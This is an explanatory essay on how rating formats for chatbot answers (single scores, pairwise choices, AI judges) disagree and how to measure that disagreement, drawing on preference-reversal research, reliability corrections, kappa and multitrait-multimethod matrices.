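Careless answers cannot explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which choices and prices reflect the same true preferences but people sometimes misreport them, and its equations had no real-number solution for these data. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. They still priced the $ bet higher after 56% of their choices of the P bet, while the opposite reversal followed 11% of their choices of the $ bet.

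The researchers argued that reversals happen because people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. Later work generalized this into the compatibility hypothesis, that an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the response. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two.

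Chatbot raters don't set prices, and earlier experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the odds. Their betting results therefore show that preferences can reverse, but not that scores and choices of chatbot answers will conflict. For the two answers about medicine, compatibility predicts little, because neither accuracy nor presentation comes as a number. It would matter if the rating page showed an automatic readability score from 1 to 7 beside each answer, because raters using the same scale would probably give that score too much weight, which would help B.

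**The most important attribute.** Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. If someone filled in less than $55 million, the actual cost of the programme that saved more lives, the researchers inferred that this person would reject it at that cost. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured that programme.

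The researchers concluded that the most important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they put a number on a trade-off. Slovic explains that picking the option that is better on the main attribute is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to justify. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people also favoured the main attribute when judging how strongly they preferred one option, while ratings fell between choices and the numerical tasks. The gap between ratings and choices is therefore probably smaller than the one in the road-safety study, and graded comparisons may favour the main attribute as plain ones do.

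If raters care most about accuracy and can see that A is more accurate, this effect should make A do better in comparisons than in ratings. For two birthday poems, where style may matter most, it would help the better-written one.

**Attributes that are hard to judge alone.** Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and others saw only one. Their average prices were:

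| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Both dictionaries in view | $19 | $27 |
| One dictionary in view | $24 | $20 |

The gap between the separate prices could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the difference between the two rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hsee argues that few students knew whether 10,000 entries was a lot, while anyone could tell that a torn cover was bad. Seeing both dictionaries made the number of entries easy to judge.

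In a later experiment, he changed how easy an attribute was to judge. Students priced two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*). Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the one with more room, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. When students knew the usual range of distortion, those who saw only one player also offered more for better sound, $222 compared with $177, so the reversal disappeared.

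In a single answer, presentation is usually easy to judge but accuracy often isn't, so this hypothesis predicts that B will do better in separate ratings and A in comparisons. But Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction is better, as everyone knows that more entries are better in a dictionary. A rater who sees two different doses may realize that one is wrong without knowing which. Comparison should therefore help raters notice omissions, such as a warning that only one answer contains, more than it helps them judge facts they don't know. The CD player study also suggests that showing raters examples of poor, typical and excellent answers first could improve single ratings.

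### Separating the response from the view

The experiment closest to comparing ratings with choices, described by Hsee and colleagues, asked people to judge settlements of a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. 75% of people found the first more acceptable when they judged the settlements in pairs, but 71% rated the second higher when they saw settlements one at a time.

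People here both gave a different kind of response and saw one settlement instead of two. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested these changes separately with bets, and found that the number of options people saw mattered more than the kind of response they gave. Whether they chose or set prices, people preferred the riskier bets when they saw them one at a time and the safer bets when they saw them in pairs.

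A company that compares single ratings with choices changes both how many answers raters see at once and how they respond. To separate the two effects, it can have a third group see both answers and score each from 1 to 7. If the gain is large in single ratings but small in side-by-side scores, the cause is probably that raters judged the answers alone. If the gain shrinks only when raters choose, the cause is more likely that they were choosing instead of scoring.

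### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

If two formats still disagree, there may be no underlying preference that would show which one is right. Slovic argues that people facing complex or unfamiliar options often have no preference until someone asks, and then build one using whatever the question makes prominent.

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. On this view, first answers to an unfamiliar question contain many mistakes, and experience removes them.

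Plott had tried to get rid of preference reversals himself. In 1979 he and David Grether listed 13 possible objections to the psychologists' experiments and designed an experiment to address them. They paid participants for their decisions, let them say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions. The reversals remained, but later experiments eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

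Those results fit Plott's account, but they don't settle the dispute. Someone who loses money whenever a price conflicts with a choice can learn to make the two match without discovering anything about their own tastes. Feedback about the options themselves would provide better evidence. For example, raters could run code a chatbot wrote and then judge more code in either format. If groups using different formats moved towards the same verdict without any penalty for disagreement, that would support Plott.

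If a company's rating formats disagree, the best response depends on whether raters discover preferences they already have or construct them while rating. If they discover them, the ratings from at least one format contain mistakes, and the company should train its raters and see whether the gap closes. If they construct them, more practice may only teach raters a convention, and the company should use the format closest to how people will use the chatbot. Most users read one answer at a time, which would favour single ratings even if comparisons are more consistent.

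Whether raters have stable preferences or construct them while answering may depend on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but expect raters to construct preferences more often in ambiguous or value-laden cases. They also think a constructed preference can be informative. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which developers can reasonably use.

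### Which formats to combine

The most useful addition to the company's single ratings is a choice between the old and new answers, shown in random order with a tie option. A smaller set of side-by-side scores would help explain any disagreement between the two formats. The company should use the same prompts and answers in every format and assign raters to formats at random, so that a difference between groups of raters isn't mistaken for a difference between formats. The table shows what these and other pairs of formats can test.

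| Format pair | What differs | What stays the same | Artifact the pair can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 score and 1–10 score | Number of scale points | Raters see one answer and score it | Bunching caused by a short scale |
| Agree/disagree item and direct question about the same quality | Wording of the item | Raters see one answer and judge one quality | Acquiescence |
| Single score and side-by-side scores | Whether the other answer is in view | Raters use the same scale | Too little weight on qualities that are hard to judge alone |
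| Side-by-side scores and choice | Form of the response | Raters see both answers | Personal use of the scale, or extra weight on the main attribute in choices |
| Single score and choice | The view and the form of the response | Raters read the same answers | Any artifact in the two rows above, but not which one |
| Choice with the new answer first and choice with it second | Order | Raters choose between the same answers | Order effects |
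| Choice with and without a tie option | Whether raters must name a winner | Raters see both answers | Forced winners between equals |
| Overall score and attribute scores | Whether raters judge named qualities | Raters see one answer and use the same scale | Unstated weights in the overall score |

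## Measuring agreement between formats against ordinary noise

The company now asks raters to choose between old and new answers as well as to score them. The two formats will disagree on some pairs, partly because people who judge the same answer twice don't always reach the same verdict. Suppose scores and choices agree on 70% of pairs. The change of format matters a great deal if repeated choices agree 95% of the time, but hardly at all if they agree only 72% of the time. The company therefore has to measure how often repeated judgments agree within each format.

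### A matched design

Two rating sessions can supply all the figures. The company takes 400 prompts, each with an old and a new answer, and gives each pair to five raters. The same five people judge the pair again a week later. In each session they either score the two answers separately, mixed in among other answers, or choose between them with a tie option. A random draw decides which formats a pair gets:

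| First session | A week later | Pairs | What the two sessions show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Scores | 100 | How well scores agree with themselves |
| Choice | Choice | 100 | How well choices agree with themselves |
| Scores | Choice | 100 | How well the formats agree |
| Choice | Scores | 100 | How well the formats agree when choices come first |

Because the same people judge the same answers, stricter raters or harder prompts can't cause a difference between formats. The last two rows show whether seeing a pair side by side changes the scores people give later. The delay makes it harder for raters to match their choices to the scores they remember.

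The delay between the two ratings has to be the same in every row. If raters used the same format again after ten minutes but switched formats after a week, memory would raise the agreement within formats, and ordinary changes of mind over the week would look like an effect of format.

The company also needs one number per pair from each format. For scores, it subtracts the old answer's mean score from the new answer's. For choices, it subtracts the share of raters who chose the old answer from the share who chose the new one. If three raters choose the new answer, one chooses the old one and one calls a tie, the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

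### Reliability and the correction for noise

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that would appear again if the raters repeated their judgments. The correlation between the two sessions estimates reliability for the pairs that kept the same format. Suppose that correlation is 0.70 for scores and 0.75 for choices, while the correlation across formats is 0.55.

A correlation of 0.55 looks weak, but noise in both formats kept it from reaching 1. To see how far noise lowers it, write each measure as a stable part plus noise: x = T_x + e_x for scores and y = T_y + e_y for choices. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, it adds to the variance of x and y but not to their covariance. The observed correlation is then the correlation between the stable parts, shrunk by the two reliabilities:

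r_xy = r(T_x, T_y) × √(r_xx r_yy)

Two formats that measured exactly the same thing would therefore correlate at √(0.70 × 0.75) = 0.72. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum gives a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

r_xy / √(r_xx r_yy) = 0.55 / 0.72 = 0.76

Noise explains much of the gap between 0.55 and 1, but probably not all of it. With 200 pairs that changed format, the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.45 to 0.64, or 0.61 to 0.88 after correction. The true interval is wider because this calculation treats the reliabilities as exact. The company would still have to explain a difference between the formats.

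The raw correlation also depends on how many raters a company hires. If this company doubled its raters, and averaging only reduced noise, the reliabilities would rise to 0.82 and 0.86 and the raw correlation to 0.64. The corrected correlation would stay at 0.76.

### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that noise in one format is unrelated to noise in the other. If people use both formats in one sitting, a careless first impression can affect both. The raw correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further. This is one way the corrected value can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

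Low reliability causes the same problem because correcting for it magnifies sampling error. Suppose a study of 100 pairs finds a correlation of 0.30 between two formats with reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.40. The corrected correlation is 0.80, which suggests strong agreement. But the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from 0.11 to 0.47, so the corrected interval runs from 0.29 to 1.25, which is too wide to distinguish weak agreement from perfect agreement.

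The reliability estimates also have to match the study design. Personal tastes count as stable when reliability is estimated from the same people repeating their judgments, but as noise when it is estimated from agreement between different people. If the same people use both formats, their tastes raise the correlation between formats, so dividing by agreement between different people corrects for differences in taste that didn't lower it.

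The experiment with gesturing characters by Wolfert, Girard and colleagues shows how much such details can matter. After attention checks, 100 people remained who had used both formats on the same videos, in a balanced order but with no delay and no repeats. The videos' average scores in the two formats had a Kendall's tau of 0.44 to 0.46. The reliability of averages over 12 people was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons. Putting 0.45 and these reliabilities into the formula gives 0.65.

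But the formula is for Pearson correlations, and Kendall's tau is usually lower for the same data. If the scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.45 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.65, and the corrected value becomes 0.94. The same experiment can therefore suggest either moderate or almost perfect agreement. The 0.94 is probably too high, because people used both formats in one sitting and the reliabilities came from agreement between different people.

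Single choices are also hard to compare with scores because they are so coarse. Suppose a rater always chooses the answer they scored higher. The two formats never conflict, yet if the gaps in score follow a bell curve, their correlation with the choices is only 0.80, even though there is no noise to correct for. For single judgments, it is better to convert the scores into wins, ties and losses and count how often they match the choices.

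The correction removes only noise. A lasting bias that both formats share counts towards the reliability of each, so the corrected correlation could be 1 even with that bias present.

### Cohen's kappa

Some verdicts will match by chance, so a count of matches has to allow for this. Suppose scores and choices each favour the new answer on 90 of 100 pairs and the old answer on the other 10, and the verdicts match on 84 pairs. Randomly shuffling the verdicts within each format would still produce about 82 matches, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

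Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the verdicts achieve:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Both formats strongly favour the new chatbot, but they barely agree on which ten prompts it handled worse. A low kappa is therefore a reason not to use either format to pick out the prompts on which the chatbot didn't improve, though it doesn't count against the claim that the chatbot improved on average.

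### The 60% disagreement reported in 2023

The headline result of Bansal and colleagues was that ratings and rankings (their name for pairwise choices) disagreed on about 60% of pairs, both for crowd workers and for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. The human results in full were:

| Verdict from ratings | Choice: tie | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
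| First answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of the mismatches (45.0% of pairs), only one format gave a tie. The two formats gave opposite preferences in another 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%). GPT-3.5-Turbo produced fewer reversals, 8.9%, because it gave more ties.

Kappa is still low. The verdicts matched on 40.6% of pairs, and the row and column totals imply that 33.0% would have matched by chance, so κ = (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330) = 0.11. But this form of kappa treats a tie versus a narrow win as just as large a disagreement as two opposite verdicts. The paper used a more lenient rule to measure agreement between people, giving a full point for a match and half a point if only one of the verdicts was a tie. Under that rule, agreement across formats is 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%.

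Agreement between people within the ranking format was 62.7%. By this measure, changing the format did no more damage than changing the person.

Neither figure is impressive. Half credit for ties makes a high score easy to reach, and shuffled verdicts would have scored about 56% across formats. The crowd workers' choices were so noisy that changing the format could not have reduced agreement much. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with conflicting verdicts tended to have answers with closer ratings, where one would expect noise to decide the result.

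The two agreement rates are also not exactly comparable. The 62.7% figure comes from comparing one person's choice with the pooled choice of three others, while the comparison across formats pooled three people's judgments on both sides. Pooling reduces noise, which gave the comparison across formats an advantage.

To see how large that advantage could be, suppose there are no ties and each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. A majority of three then picks it 78% of the time. That majority agrees with another single rater on 61% of pairs and with a separate majority of three on 66%. A fair baseline for the 2023 study might likewise be several points above 62.7%, which would leave room for a real effect of format.

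Different people also worked in each format, 13 on ratings and 13 on rankings, so any remaining gap could come from differences between the two groups. Pooling the ratings may have created some of the ties. When the researchers analyzed agreement between people, they averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same when comparing formats, an answer with a mean of 4.67 would tie with one at 5.33.

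The 60% figure is therefore a correct count of unequal verdicts, but it doesn't show that people usually prefer a different answer when asked in a different way. Ratings and rankings contradicted each other on about one pair in seven, and the study can't separate the effect of format on those pairs from noise and differences between the groups. Its results on trained models, which average over hundreds of prompts, need a separate test.

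The same problem affects a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings of answers shown side by side with the ratings of single answers. The verdicts differed on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggested that people attend to different qualities in the two formats, which may be right. But they didn't collect a second round of single ratings, which might have differed from the first almost as often.

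### The same experts in both formats

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the matched design. In this study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day rest, the same experts compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

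Experts agreed with one another more when they compared:

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W among the five experts | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Fleiss' kappa for verdicts on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same verdict | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total time spent by all experts | 108 hours | 7 hours |

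Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W is higher for comparisons than for ratings partly because the comparisons provide more data. An expert rated each painting's composition once but compared it with that of about 24 other paintings, and combining those comparisons into a ranking averages out some of the noise.

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, removes that advantage. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings into a win, tie or loss for the same 612 pairs, so both formats had one verdict per pair. Experts still agreed more when making comparisons, in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. But one expert's comparisons took about seven hours on average, as long as all 15 experts' ratings combined. The company could use that time to collect many more ratings, which might close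 the gap.

The figures 0.795 and 0.697 measure agreement between experts who use the same format, not agreement between formats. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.995 between two sets of final scores, but these come from two formulas applied to the same comparisons and the same reference ratings, so the correlation isn't evidence about agreement between formats either.

The correlations between experts provide a target for such a test. If the format made no difference to which paintings the experts thought better, one expert's ranking from ratings should correlate with another expert's ranking from comparisons at about √(0.739 × 0.621) = 0.68. A correlation near 0.68 would mean that changing the format added no disagreement beyond the usual differences between experts, while one of 0.45 would point to a real format effect. Zhao and colleagues say they will release the raw judgments,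 which would let others calculate this correlation.

Two features of the design would complicate the answer. The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, and already knowing the paintings may have made their comparisons steadier. Each expert also judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same verdict on between 78% and 93% of them, but as few as ten other pairs separated a repeat from the original. Memory may have raised those figures, so they are too high a baseline for comparing formats used two days apart.

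### People who rate the same exchange differently

Unlike experts judging paintings, who usually have a view, raters of chatbot answers sometimes have nothing to judge. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same exchange three times, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and answer from the same model, with an average gap of 35 points.

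The researchers started with pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded identical exchanges with similar scores. These cases therefore don't show how often people contradict themselves.

The larger sample behind the 44 cases doesn't give the missing rate either. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 had identical answers. In the other 71, the person may have scored the answers differently because one was better.

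A second dataset, PluriHarms, provides a fairer estimate because nobody selected the cases for having different scores. People rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In the 281 cases where one person rated both versions, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Since the wording changed, these figures combine noise with sensitivity to wording.

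Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to people having no view and 14 to people forming a view on the spot. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were in the first group. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide the cause.

Even so, it suggests that the company should calculate reliability separately for different kinds of prompt. If the company samples real conversations, many will contain exchanges like the greeting, and people's scores for them will be close to random in any format. A single reliability figure would average these with questions on which people have firm views. With separate figures, the company may find that results differ between formats only on prompts where the same rater also gives different scores when asked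 again.

However, repeating a question can't detect a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent. If the company meant "helpful" to include emotional support, neither repeating the question nor changing its format would reveal the misunderstanding.

### Repeating an AI judge

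AI judges are easier to test, since a model can judge the same pair 50 times without remembering its earlier verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) did this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, in random order, and gave each answer 50 scores from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its own most common verdict. The rate was only 2.9% on 14 of the pairs but 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan deliberately chose good, closely matched answers, so judges would probably be more consistent on a more ordinary sample.

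The company needs to know how often two single verdicts from the same judge would conflict, which is more often than one verdict departs from the judge's majority. If a judge goes against its majority 23.6% of the time, two of its verdicts will differ about 36% of the time. Over all 29 pairs, two verdicts from the same judge would differ perhaps a fifth of the time. If the company asked one of these judges for a single score and a single choice per pair, it should expect at least some mismatches from this inconsistency, even if the format had no effect.

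Repeating the question helps, but difficult pairs need more repeats. A majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. On the 15 less stable pairs, a majority of 15 verdicts matched it only 90% of the time. Setting the models to give their most probable output reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. That makes a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

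The scores were also noisy, with a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a margin of error of about 1.2 points for a single score. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges often chose a clear winner. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate differences or create them.

The data don't quite support that conclusion. It rests on a statistical test of whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's across all 29 questions, and they didn't. The answers to a given question could still differ in quality, with each model ahead on some questions. Averaging 50 scores also removes most of the noise. If scores were equally noisy on every question, noise alone would create an average gap of about 0.10 points, which is smaller than the gap for either judge. Some of the clear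 choices may therefore reflect small but real differences that a single score would miss.

Anyone who repeats an AI judge's verdicts should also check that each repeat is a new response. When Anand first collected repeated scores, 99.8% were identical to the originals because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier responses and returned those. If he hadn't noticed, he would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

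### More prompts or more judges

Collecting more verdicts from a judge averages out its random errors but does not remove its preferences. If one AI judge consistently gives the new chatbot half a point more than other judges do, the extra half point would remain even if the company added a thousand prompts.

Anand worked out what this means for benchmarks scored by AI judges. Let σ²_s be the variance that comes from real differences between systems, and σ²_sj the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems. As the number of prompts grows, the other sources of error shrink towards zero, and the reliability of a single judge approaches

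σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so adding prompts can't raise reliability above this ceiling. Adding judges can, because averaging over k judges divides σ²_sj by k.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges using a general 0–5 scoring guide. The panel included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.80, just short of the usual standard for reliable measurement. Reaching that standard with 30 questions took five judges.

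The same analysis gives the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect. With 80 MT-Bench questions and one judge from the full panel, it was 0.54 points, so a single AI judge of this kind couldn't have confirmed the company's gain of 0.33 points on this scale. Anand's variances imply that even with unlimited questions, the limit would be about 0.47 points for one judge, 0.34 for two and 0.27 for three, so the company would need at least three judges. Researchers often ignore this limit. All 17 of the MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered from papers were too small for one judge to detect.

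The ceiling barely limits comparisons. Anand had four AI judges compare each of 12 systems with the same rival on 24 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. The judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured, and the ceiling for one judge was 0.986. The sample was small, but even the bottom of the 95% interval, 0.934, was above every ceiling he found for scores.

Comparisons with few prompts are still imprecise despite that high ceiling. With one judge shown each pair of answers in both orders, the smallest detectable difference was 19 percentage points with 30 prompts and 10 points with 500. Both are larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7 points. A system also won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. If the company always showed its AI judge the new answer first, that effect alone would be larger than the median published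 gain.

A company that compares formats using AI judges can reduce random error by repeating verdicts and adding prompts, but it needs several judges to find out whether a difference between scores and choices is specific to one judge. Judges from different developers are more useful for this, because Anand found that the open-weight models he tested disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them.

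Human raters have the same limitation, and theirs can be worse. In SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, Anand compared how strongly individual raters favoured particular systems with how much the systems really differed. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

Yet as the AI judges' scores became more consistent, their agreement with the experts rose only somewhat. Moving from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96. With the same change, Kendall's tau between the judges' and experts' rankings of systems rose from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stopped rising well before the largest panel.

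## Using several attributes to see whether raters distinguish them

The company also wants to know whether its new answers are more accurate. It has some raters score each answer's accuracy from 1 to 7 and others choose the more accurate of two answers. If the formats agree, raters are judging something consistently, but they may be calling an answer more accurate because they like it better. Asking about a second attribute as well, such as clarity, is a better check of whether they are judging accuracy. If they are, they should sometimes find one answer more accurate and the other clearer.

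Psychologists met this problem in tests that correlated with each other but also with tests of something else. In 1936 Robert L. Thorndike studied a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental ability. Three parts of the social test had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, which could be read as weak agreement. But they had a higher average correlation, 0.33, with parts of the mental ability test that used a different kind of task. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, used this case to argue that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other things.

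### The matrix and its criteria

Their remedy was to measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other. The resulting table is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

For each pair of old and new answers, the company calculates four numbers: the gap in rated accuracy, the gap in rated clarity, and the new answer's lead in votes for "more accurate" and for "clearer". Suppose they correlate as follows, with reliabilities in brackets:

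| | Accuracy, rated | Clarity, rated | Accuracy, compared | Clarity, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated | (0.73) | | | |
| Clarity, rated | 0.70 | (0.78) | | |
| Accuracy, compared | 0.55 | 0.52 | (0.73) | |
| Clarity, compared | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 | (0.78) |

The first of Campbell and Fiske's four criteria concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. The last column of the next table shows an invented matrix in which raters do separate the attributes.

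| Criterion | The company's matrix | A matrix that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The same attribute correlates well across formats | Met: 0.55 and 0.60 | Met: 0.65 and 0.68 |
| 2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between different attributes across formats | Barely met: 0.52 | Met: 0.25 |
| 3. They are also higher than the ones between different attributes within a format | Not met: 0.70 | Met: 0.35 |
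| 4. The attributes are related in the same pattern within and across formats | Needs a third attribute | Needs a third attribute |

The accuracy ratings predict which answer other raters will call clearer (0.52) almost as well as they predict which one those raters will call more accurate (0.55). With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for that difference of 0.03 runs from about −0.06 to 0.12, and the company would need around 1,700 pairs to distinguish it from zero. If it looked only at the first criterion, it would see 0.55 and 0.60 and conclude that its raters could judge both attributes.

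The third criterion is the hardest to meet. Campbell and Fiske thought most measures of individual differences would fail it, and most of the published matrices they collected did. Failing it means that accuracy ratings have more in common with clarity ratings than with another measure of accuracy, though the ratings can still be useful.

The fourth criterion requires at least three attributes, because two attributes have only one correlation between them, which can't form a pattern. Verbosity would be a good third choice. Campbell and Fiske advise including attributes expected to be unrelated, since this makes the matrix easier to interpret. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal to organize language-model evaluation around such matrices, requires traits to be unrelated. The original criteria allow attributes to correlate, as long as different measures of the same attribute correlate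 more strongly.

The best matrix that Campbell and Fiske found came from a study in which staff and teammates rated 124 clinical psychology students on 22 traits, and the students also rated themselves. Students' and teammates' ratings of the students' assertiveness correlated at 0.46, which was higher than any correlation between assertiveness and cheerfulness or three other selected traits, whoever did the rating. But students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48). Raters could distinguish assertiveness from cheerfulness but not reliably from talkativeness, a more similar trait. A company that asks raters about "helpful", "useful" and "relevant" should expect the same difficulty.

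### One impression counted several times

When ratings of different attributes correlate too highly, researchers usually suspect the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the rating of each attribute. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. He had found, for example, that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought was unreasonably high.

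That argument relies on common sense about how intelligence and voice quality are related. A matrix that Campbell and Fiske took from a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo provides better evidence, because it includes objective measures of both attributes. Peers rated 166 people's intelligence and effort, and the two ratings correlated at 0.66, while the objective measures correlated at only 0.10. The peer ratings of intelligence also correlated just as strongly with the objective measure of effort as with the objective measure of intelligence (0.46 for each), so peers seem to have confused the two.

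The halo effect makes a list of gains look like more evidence than it is. Suppose the company reports that its new answers scored higher on accuracy, clarity, tone and usefulness. All four scores could have risen because people formed a better overall impression of the new answers, perhaps from their layout. Four ratings that correlate at 0.70 with each other contain about as much independent information as 1.3 unrelated ratings, since 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.70) ≈ 1.3.

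Raters of chatbot answers show signs of the problem. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people scored answers on five attributes, and scores for helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.943. Some correlation is expected, because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone, but this one is too high for that to be the whole explanation. After filtering, agreement between raters was 0.79 on both attributes. The average of three such raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.92, so if errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the averages could not be expected to correlate above 0.92 even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single rater's correctness score at 0.63, which would lower the limit to about 0.84 if helpfulness scores were equally noisy.

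Raters' errors on one attribute therefore seem to carry over to the other. A halo effect could cause this, but so could an overlooked mistake, since a rater who misses a wrong date will overrate both correctness and helpfulness.

Coherence had a much lower correlation with helpfulness, 0.498, but this may not mean that raters could tell the two apart. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, leaving little variation to correlate with helpfulness, and *Poolwise* gives a reliability of 0.26 for a single rater. Each attribute must be measured reliably before a low correlation between them can show that raters distinguish them.

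Expert raters can also have trouble distinguishing attributes. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) built a matrix from the expert ratings in SummEval, treating each expert as a separate method. Most attributes passed, but one expert's ratings of coherence and relevance sometimes correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlations between different experts' ratings of the same attribute (0.69 to 0.81). The instructions defined the two as different qualities.

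AI judges show halo as well, though perhaps no more than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 AI judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five skills. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so the study first removed what a statistical model could predict from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each skill. The scores for different skills still correlated at between 0.15 and 0.49, depending on the judge. When the judges scored English essays on the same traits as trained human raters, and a single model analysed both sets of scores, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two humans. The judges had looked worse than the humans when the comparison used their scores on the Brazilian essays.

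For six of the cheaper AI judges, asking about each skill in a separate request reduced the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also asks about one criterion at a time. A company with human raters could have different people rate accuracy and clarity, so that one person's mood or oversight can't affect both scores. Each rater would still form an overall impression of the answer, and those impressions may be similar.

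Ratings that separate attributes more sharply aren't always better. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human experts with an AI reviewer on feedback that AI tutors wrote for students. The experts judged the feedback more as a whole, while the AI reviewer separated the items on the scoring guide "more mechanically". An expert can be right to connect the items, since vague feedback, for example, is also hard to act on.

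### When good answers are good in several ways

High correlations between attributes don't prove that there is a halo effect. A chatbot that understands a question better may make fewer mistakes and also explain itself better. The matrix can't distinguish this real link from a halo effect, in which raters' overall impressions shape their ratings in both formats, because either would raise the correlations between accuracy and clarity within each format and across formats.

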